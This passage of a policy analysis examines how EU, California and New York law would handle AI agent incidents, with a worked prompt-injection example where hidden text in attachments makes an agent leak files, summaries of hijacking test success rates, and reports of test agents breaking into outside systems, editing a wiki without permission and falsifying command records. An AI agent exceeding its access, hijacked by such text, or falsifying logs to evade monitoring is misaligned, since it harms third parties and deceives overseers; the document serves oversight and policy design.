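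An exemption for earlier systems may matter more in the long run. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules never apply to it unless the provider later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Providers often update agents, and replacing the underlying model could well be a significant change, but the provider would be the first to judge that.

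The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws even in products they sold years ago. They don't have to report cases they knew about before 11 September 2026.

### The reporting platform

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its Single Reporting Platform on the day the duty began. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, a manufacturer chooses a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT, another name for a CERT), normally the one in the country where it makes its main cybersecurity decisions, and files one notice for the whole EU. ENISA sees the notice at the same time as the national team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

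In exceptional circumstances, the national team can delay sharing the details, and ENISA then receives only part of the notice. This is sensible because the platform will hold descriptions of flaws that attackers are using and manufacturers have not yet fixed.

The compulsory part of the platform is therefore working, but two missing features limit its value for agents. Companies can't yet submit reports automatically from their own systems, which will be a nuisance for manufacturers with many products. More seriously, the platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports of unexploited vulnerabilities or near-misses. ENISA says anyone will be able to submit these in "a future phase", but gives no date.

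Finding out how much manufacturers are reporting will also take time. ENISA has to publish a trend report every two years, and the first is due within 24 months of the reporting duty taking effect, so it may not appear until September 2028.

### One flaw in a bank and a hospital

Suppose a Dutch company starts selling an office agent in January 2028, built on a model it rents from a large American developer. A bank installs, on its own servers, an edition designed to assess people's loan applications. A hospital uses a general edition through a web browser to sort doctors' letters and book appointments. Both editions share a flaw that lets hidden text in an attachment make the agent send out files or change records without anyone's approval.

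| | Nobody has exploited the flaw | An attacker steals loan files from the bank | An attacker cancels hospital appointments and a patient is seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report | Probably a report by the Dutch company | No report |
| Article 55 | No report | Possibly a report by the model's developer | Possibly a report by the model's developer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | A report by the Dutch company | Probably a report by the Dutch company |

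In February, a researcher tells the company about the flaw. None of the three duties requires a report, however dangerous the flaw is, because no attacker has used it and nobody has suffered harm. By then the Cyber Resilience Act will require the company, as a manufacturer, to fix the flaw, and the company can also obtain a CVE identifier for it. But it doesn't have to tell any public body until an attack occurs, even if it knows that hundreds of other customers are running the same agent.

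In March, an attacker sends the bank a loan application with hidden text, and the agent emails out other customers' files. The bank notices at 10am on Monday and tells the Dutch company at 10am on Tuesday. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company must send an early warning by 10am on Wednesday and a fuller notice by 10am on Friday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. A fix for prompt injection may never be available, so the company would have to count the 14 days from a mitigation, such as removing the agent's permission to send email. The final report has no deadline if nobody can agree on what counts as a mitigation.

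The company must also report under Article 73, because the bank's edition is a high-risk system and the theft probably breaches data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The 15-day limit can start when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the provider hears about it later. The company should count from Monday, when the bank noticed, in case the authority does.

Banks already report major technology incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman concludes from the Commission's draft guidance that AI systems in financial services need an additional AI Act report only when fundamental rights are involved. Article 73, however, limits this exemption to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting rules. That would include a bank that built its own agent, but not necessarily a software company that sells to banks. The distinction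 would matter if the agent had caused serious damage to property, though it makes no difference for stolen customer files.

Article 73 does not apply in the hospital case, even though a patient was seriously harmed, because the company sold the general edition for office work and it is therefore not high-risk. The article would apply if the company had sold the agent for triage of emergency patients. If the agent were part of a medical device, the company would report the injury under medical-device law and would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes such devices.

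The American developer may have to report both attacks under Article 55 if its model has systemic risk and contributed to the harm. But it has no contract with the bank or the hospital and may never hear of the attacks. The Dutch company has little reason to tell the developer unless their contract requires it. The Code's deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

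One attack could thus produce reports to a cybersecurity team, a market surveillance authority and the AI Office, each describing part of the attack. ENISA's form already has a field for a CVE identifier. If companies put the same identifier in their AI Act reports, officials could easily match the reports.

### Hosted services, open-source agents and test agents

The hospital uses the agent through a browser, and the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover software offered only as an online service. It does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, such as the server behind a phone app. In the example, the Dutch company probably has to report the hospital attack because the bank's installed edition contains the same flaw. If the company sold only the browser version, it would have no duty to report under the Act. Other EU rules on network security require many cloud companies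 and hospitals to report significant incidents, but they also don't require a report on a flaw that nobody has exploited.

This gap affects some of the most widely used assistants. Even if the Article 14 duty had already applied, Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak, the flaw in its hosted Copilot assistant, because there was no known exploitation. If attackers had exploited the flaw, whether Microsoft had to report it would have depended on whether Copilot counted as part of an installed product.

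The Cyber Resilience Act treats companies that sell open-source software differently from organisations that support its development, which it calls "stewards". A company that builds an open-source agent into a commercial product is a manufacturer and must report exploited flaws now. A foundation that maintains the agent will have a reporting duty only from 11 December 2027, and only to the extent that it is involved in developing it. An unpaid programmer who publishes an agent has no reporting duty. A flaw in OpenClaw could therefore be reportable in one company's product while nobody has a duty to report it in the free version, which may have many more users.

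The definition of an exploited vulnerability is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A criminal who hijacks an agent clearly qualifies, but a developer's own test agent may not if nobody told it to attack anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found flaws in a third-party program, and the maker of a similar program could argue that it has nothing to report because no malicious person was behind the attack. The Commission could settle this by stating that unauthorised exploitation by an agent counts whatever the developer intended, since the manufacturer needs to fix the flaw just as quickly in either case.

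The AI Act does not make clear whether it covers an agent that escapes from an internal test. It excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (text marked up by Osborne Clarke, 2026). It also excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could describe an escaped agent as part of an internal test, and a regulator could reply that an agent attacking a live server is in real-world conditions in the ordinary sense of the term. The events of summer 2026 raised this question for the Commission almost as soon as it could enforce the Act.

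### The first requests for information

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions AI agents among the uses of these models. It also says that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyber offence. The Office can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can request access to the model, including its source code, and that providers that refuse face fines.

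OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their agents' intrusions by 31 July, according to The Financial Express. In late August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

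On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, a German wiki written by software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside investigators found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July. The agents used the wiki to store results and leave hints for later agents, and some also tried to exploit flaws in the site. They had permission to read the wiki but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*.

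The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI had filed the report. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported "without undue delay". It is also doubtful that the company had to report at all. Hennis (2026) raises the same doubt in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, and the definition of a serious incident supports it. Thousands of unwanted edits are a nuisance to a wiki's owners, but they would be hard to classify as serious harm to property. If the report was voluntary, it is encouraging evidence of OpenAI's caution, but it is little help in predicting what a less cooperative company would do.

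The Hugging Face attack is a better candidate for compulsory reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The regulator's case was unusually strong because one of the two models involved was already on public sale. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the developer will have a much stronger argument that the Act doesn't apply.

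In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these requests to the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough.

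The AI Office can ask about OpenAI's safeguards, which METR had agreed not to examine, and can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. This gives it an advantage over METR and the individual members of Congress who asked OpenAI for information, none of whom could compel the company to answer. But the AI Office asked after the events had become public. Nothing in the 2026 cases shows that EU reporting duties have yet revealed an unknown agent incident.

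### Does the Act rely too much on checks before sale?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the AI Act can regulate agents adequately, even once it fully applies. They argue that its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. Much of the Act therefore depends on assessments and documents that providers prepare before sale. Agents don't fit these assumptions well, because their operators keep giving them new tools and data. The bank in the example could make the flaw far more dangerous by connecting its agent to another database, without changing the agent's software.

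Their opening example comes from a small shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better there, but when the same system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were trivial, and a shop isn't a high-risk system, but the example supports their argument because good results in the developer's own office were poor evidence of what would happen when strangers tried to trick the agent.

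The Act does have tools for the period after sale. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use under a written plan. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police unsafe products, can investigate a system and order its withdrawal. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office its own powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. For those systems it can:

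- enter business premises in the EU and copy records
- order a company to keep data and to explain how its system works
- bring in outside experts and auditors
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that defies it

The Act still applies after a product is sold, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that oversight at that stage is intermittent. The post-market powers partly address this, but the provider does the continuous monitoring, and it sees only its own product and has a reason to judge problems leniently. An authority may look at the results only after a complaint or a serious incident. No provision requires it to compare the bank's agent with a rival product that has the same weakness.

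The monitoring will also start late, because the first high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The Commission has until three months before then, 2 September, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. An earlier version of the law would have let the Commission impose a standard plan. Lawmakers removed that power to give companies more flexibility, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

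Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action on agents. The amended Act supports their argument. A national authority supervises the office agent because a Dutch company sells it, but the AI Office would normally supervise it if the American developer of the same model sold it. A national authority that suspects a problem in a system under the AI Office must send a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The agents' activity on DseWiki lasted less than two months, so it could have ended before the Office answered such a request.

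The AI Office's capacity is harder to judge from outside. In spring 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is a substantial increase, but searching agents' records can take far more computing power and time than METR's small team had. The amended Act requires the Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process, so the money is not guaranteed. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on the systems it supervises, but only after it has done the work.

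National authorities are probably in a worse position. Lawmakers cited the slow creation of these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which suggests that several countries were not ready to handle even conventional AI. A small country's authority could receive its first report about a hijacked lending agent with seven days to act and no staff who have examined one before. The AI Office could help by lending specialists, and the amendments already let it borrow experts from national authorities if those authorities agree.

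## California's and New York's incident reporting laws

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but a few US states now require incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws target catastrophes, so they cover very little of what has gone wrong with AI agents so far.

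### Who must report, and what

Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

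Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical values set in training), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
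- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

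New York's definitions are nearly identical to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of the original provisions, and Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The table compares California's law with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains those amendments.

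| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
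| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public records law | The same |
| What the state produces | A yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary with any recommended changes to the law, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None |

In both states, the penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

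New York gave its office more information, funding and authority. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their owners and three contact people, and share the office's running costs. The office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. However, the fines are much smaller than in the original bill, which allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

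### The missing audits

California's legislature has tried twice to require outside audits. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an independent auditor, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September, the bill no longer required audits, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). Large developers now only have to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. New York legislators also considered yearly third-party audits, but the final act doesn't require them.

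In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

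### Why an emergency office receives the reports

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have sent reports to the Attorney General. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which fits the advice of an expert group that Newsom convened after his 2024 veto. In the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues examined how governments collect reports of vaccine reactions, aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and cyberattacks. They concluded that a state could save money by using existing agencies, and that reports should reach officials with relevant expertise. They also recommended requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users.

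California followed much of this advice. SB 1047 would have created a new Board of Frontier Models, whereas SB 53 uses the state's emergency office, which already contains its cybersecurity centre. The centre runs the reporting website, which developers and the public can both use, as the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. An emergency office is a reasonable choice because the law mainly addresses urgent threats to public safety.

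Companies may also be more willing to report to an emergency office than to the official who can sue them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that even mandatory reporting systems can suffer from underreporting, as with vaccine reactions, and say that legal protection for those who report can help. This advantage is probably small, because the office can pass reports to other state agencies.

California's Office of Emergency Services has limited means to study why agents fail. It must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs or inspect a model. The law only requires the reporting form to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. To compare failures, an analyst would also need to know which tools and credentials each agent had.

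California also left out Bommasani and colleagues' advice that the agency regularly review its reporting criteria. They had also suggested that legislators consider letting the agency widen those criteria. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law covers, but not how the law defines an incident.

### An intrusion and an unused flaw

The text of SB 53 excludes most cyberattacks and most unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems from incident reporting, but some press coverage made the law sound broader. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave both as examples of reportable incidents.

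OpenAI would probably not have had to report its test agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal under either state's law. The breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but it does require deception of the developer, and the known facts include no sign of that.

The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. Some of the agents falsified records of their commands during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI had not designed to elicit deception. A regulator could reasonably argue that this subverted monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the falsified entries METR found were small experiments, which hardly show a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it had to report the attack, and if it decided that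 it did not, the state might never learn that the question had arisen.

Under earlier drafts of both laws, it would have been easier to determine whether the intrusions had to be reported. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered loss of control that damaged property, and deception outside a suitable test, whether or not the deception increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have qualified. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Both intrusions would arguably have met that standard.

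Neither law requires a report when an office agent has a prompt injection flaw like EchoLeak that nobody has exploited, because the flaw has caused no harm and involves no deception by the model. If criminals later used it to steal files from thousands of companies, the theft would count only if the consequences were catastrophic. Even then it might not count, because the definition excludes cyberattacks carried out with human oversight, and a criminal directing the agent could provide that oversight.

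Both states' laws apply to whoever trained the model, so a company that sells an agent may not be covered, and many vulnerabilities in deployed agents lie outside the model. The makers of Langflow and OpenClaw could leave a serious vulnerability in their products without having to report it to either state, and the developer of the underlying model might never learn of it. Trade associations complained in 2025 that California's SB 53 overlooked companies that adapt other people's models, but they wanted to limit the original developers' obligations rather than impose new ones on those companies.

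### Has anyone reported an incident?

No public record shows whether a developer has reported any of the 2026 agent incidents under SB 53. California's reporting page lists no filings, and the reports are confidential. The first yearly summary may give a total, but it will be anonymised. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could identify the company, so the state may keep its summary vague.

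The state's actions suggest that officials didn't think the law covered the intrusions. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He would have had little need to do this if the law already covered such incidents.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, not a failure to report. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) covers an earlier, separate dispute over SB 53, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish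 risk assessments it had promised. That claim concerns the law's transparency rules, not incident reporting.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to stop them through Congress and the White House. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz promised to revive his push to bar states from making their own AI rules, calling a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic" (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but Hochul still signed the RAISE Act afterwards. IAPP reports that the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

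Neither effort had displaced the two laws by late 2026. California's 15-day deadline still applied in November, and as of 24 October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still gave New York's start date as 1 January 2027. A new act of Congress would be a more serious threat than the executive order, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has suggested making it the national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

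Both laws also let the state defer to federal standards voluntarily. Either state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead of the state's requirements. A developer that chooses the federal standards but fails to meet them breaks state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it. New York would still receive a copy of every report, but California might not.

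### Where to set the threshold

Bommasani and colleagues make the best case for starting with a narrow definition. They found that reporting systems in other fields sometimes collected so many reports that important ones were lost among trivial ones, and that a short list of harms makes reports more consistent. Agencies also have limited capacity to review reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing compulsory cyber incident reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits would probably far exceed the cost.

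Industry groups objected to the burden even under SB 53's high threshold. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. Other trade groups argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million penalty is too high for a paperwork error. The 15-day objection is weak because SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later.

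The volume of possible reports is a better argument. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or safeguards, most with no known tangible harm. If companies filed 20,000 reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take about six full-time staff. California could afford that, but it could not afford to investigate even a small share of the reports as closely as METR examined the Hugging Face attack.

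The same figure also supports a lower threshold, because it means the companies hold nearly all the evidence about how agents get past their controls, and the companies decide what to disclose. According to SB 53's findings, incident reports should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge. A law that mostly covers incidents in which people have died or been injured serves that purpose badly, because by the time an agent causes a reportable disaster, its developer may have seen the same behaviour hundreds of times.

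A good compromise could be to change the harm that triggers a report to unauthorised entry into someone else's system, as in the narrow federal duty suggested earlier. Such entry is much rarer than a bypassed safeguard. Large developers could add counts of lesser events to the summaries they already send the state every few months. Bommasani and colleagues likewise suggest matching paperwork to the severity of the incident.

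California may soon lower its threshold. In November, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals, including licensing auditors and having officials, not AI companies, choose each developer's auditor. The auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

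None of this is binding, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December. The proposed reporting changes would also cover only incidents, so a developer that knew about an unexploited flaw in a widely used agent could still keep it from the state unless an auditor found it.

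## Designs for a standing government monitoring programme

A standing programme would pay people to look for such flaws before anyone exploits them. Most of its parts already exist somewhere, but few countries have many of them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes a Beijing-based team's ratings of 24 countries, based on published evidence. The team found that 16 had fairly stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk. Only six had such arrangements for registering AI systems and auditing their activity, and only six for sharing reports of incidents and near-misses. The ratings miss anything a government does without publishing it, which could be a lot in cybersecurity.

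### The six functions

A full programme would do six things, roughly in this order.

| Function | Data | Legal power | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of where agents run | Operator, product, version, tools, permissions, contact person | A duty on public bodies and important companies to register agents | Chinese banks and state bodies that told staff to declare OpenClaw |
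| Look for exposed or misbehaving agents | Internet scans, server logs, records from go-between services | Usually none to read what a machine shows every visitor; consent or a statute to go further | Shadowserver's scans for other software |
| Test widely used agents | The product as customers get it, and attacks that testers keep updating | An agreement with the developer, or a right to demand access | The US and UK AI institutes |
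| Receive reports | What the agent did, what it could reach, how the operator had set it up | Time limits for serious cases, protection for people who report voluntarily | ENISA's platform for exploited flaws |
| Rank weaknesses by severity and spread | Possible damage, success rate, number of affected deployments | None beyond access to the data | CISA's four criteria for patching deadlines |
| Issue warnings and follow up repairs | A contact for each operator, evidence of repair | Power to order repairs, at least in public bodies | CISA's binding directives to federal agencies |

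The inventory would be the hardest part to build. A register of every agent is unrealistic when cloud companies offer one-click installation, so a government should start with its own departments and the companies it already regulates, such as banks and hospitals. Each entry could be short, but it should list what the agent can access, because the damage a flaw can do depends on the agent's access. Operators would have to update the entry whenever they connect a new tool, and many would forget. Even an incomplete list would let a CERT telephone affected hospitals on the day it learns of a flaw, instead of relying on them to read a published notice.

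Internet scans, like those that counted OpenClaw installations, can find control panels that owners have left open, but they can't detect an agent attacking someone else's website. To detect such attacks, the programme would need logs from government sites and from intermediary services such as Arquivo.pt, where Transluce found the requests to Canada's national archive. Searching these logs together could reveal one agent trying many sites, especially if the agent carried an identifier.

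### Why a scan gives only a minimum

Suppose version 3 of an office agent has a flaw that lets hidden text in an email make the agent send out files. A national CERT scans the internet and finds 10,000 installations of the agent, 4,000 of them running version 3 (all numbers here are invented). If none of those 4,000 is a duplicate or another program mistaken for the agent, at least 4,000 deployments have the flaw. The true number could be far higher, because the scanner can't detect agents behind company firewalls, which attackers can still reach by email.

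To estimate how many installations its scans miss, the CERT picks organisations at random and asks them to check their own computers. It then looks for the installations they report in its scan results.

| Invented figure | Number |
|---|---|
| Version 3 installations that the scan found | 4,000 |
| Version 3 installations that the sampled organisations found | 200 |
| Of those 200, installations that also appear in the scan | 20 |
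| Share that the scan catches (20 ÷ 200) | 10% |
| Estimated total (4,000 ÷ 0.10) | 40,000 |

The estimate is rough. With only 20 matches, the share that the scan catches could plausibly be from about 6.2% to 15%, which puts the total between roughly 27,000 and 64,000. Even the low end of that range is nearly seven times what the scan found. The calculation also assumes that agents on home computers are as visible as those in organisations.

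Now suppose that the CERT publishes a warning and its next scan finds only 1,000 installations of version 3, down from 4,000. The other 3,000 owners may have updated the software, but if they only closed the open port, all 40,000 installations would still have the flaw. The CERT would have to repeat its survey as well as its scan to find out how many owners had updated.

Records of harm have the same limitation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses public incident databases to set a lower bound on the true harm.

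### Testing the agents people use

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by NIST's AI centre, now called CAISI, describes some of the most detailed government tests of agents. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich. They gave an agent an ordinary office, travel, chat or banking task and hid a harmful instruction in the material it had to read. The hijacking succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

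The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from the US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and tested them on another, so that success wouldn't depend on familiar tasks. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. A government that relied on the old attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

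The testers also measured how often attacks succeed when repeated, using five hidden tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one try and 80% with 25 tries. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed. The 80% figure therefore suggests that some attacks hardly ever work while others eventually succeed, a difference that testers can't see from a single try.

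Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use today. More recent figures come from a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants also had to hide the attack from the user, so users would probably not report many hijackings of this kind.

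The US and UK institutes helped analyse the results. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. When a monitoring body's testers break the most resistant model, they should therefore try the same attack on its competitors and warn the companies affected.

The UK institute also took part in a larger, month-long competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. That rate includes contestants' weak attempts, so it doesn't measure a competent attacker's chance of success. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested.

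Governments can share some of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) ran joint agent tests with public institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The members cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores, which was sensible because two institutes that set up the same agent differently could get different results.

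A monitoring programme would find it harder to get access to AI systems than to work out how to test them. In May 2026, CAISI, which had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it assess their models before and after release. Developers often supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which is a good way to learn the worst it could do, but a monitoring programme would also have to test the finished products that customers use. The agreements also depend on the companies' consent. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing compulsory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

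### What a report should contain

A government needs reports from operators to learn what attackers have done to agents in real offices, because tests in simulated offices show only what attackers could do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to record when someone compromises an agent. Two editors wrote the paper with advice from 23 co-authors, who are experts at universities and at companies such as Microsoft and IBM. The co-authors advised on their own specialities, so the paper is an informed but preliminary proposal rather than an opinion survey.

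Their list has 17 items. Six describe the agent and the steps it took, including its messages, its recorded reasoning, and what it read and wrote. Seven concern its abilities, such as its tools, the identity it used and who delegated the task to it. The other four cover groups of agents and the messages between them.

Several items distinguish what the design allowed from what happened. For example, the operator should record which tools the agent could have used and which it did use. Suppose that hidden text in an invoice makes a purchasing agent pay a fraudster. If the agent was supposed to ask a manager first and didn't, the operator needs to repair the approval step. If the manager approved the payment without checking it, as managers tend to after many invoices, the step worked as designed but didn't prevent the fraud. Other companies need a different warning in each case.

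The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a gradual attack may go unrecognised for longer. For example, an agent might act in December on a false memory it stored in May, when the logs from May may already have been deleted.

Pustozerova and colleagues don't settle which of the 17 items should be compulsory. Requiring all of them would be far too much for a first notice, and some would be dangerous to send. The list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, and a report containing working tokens would itself be a security breach. Operators should keep the full record themselves and send the government a summary that lists which accounts the tokens opened.

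A good form won't solve everything. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found gaps at every stage of the process:

- Definitions of an incident differ on near-misses, and it is unclear whether one failure that recurs in many deployments counts as one incident or many.
- Categories go out of date. A system that classified incidents by the technology of ten years ago would now put most of them under "other".
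- AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses, and companies have no standard way to decide which alerts deserve attention.
- Reporting forms ask for different things and leave basic terms undefined. The European Commission's form asks for an "end date", which could be the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system.
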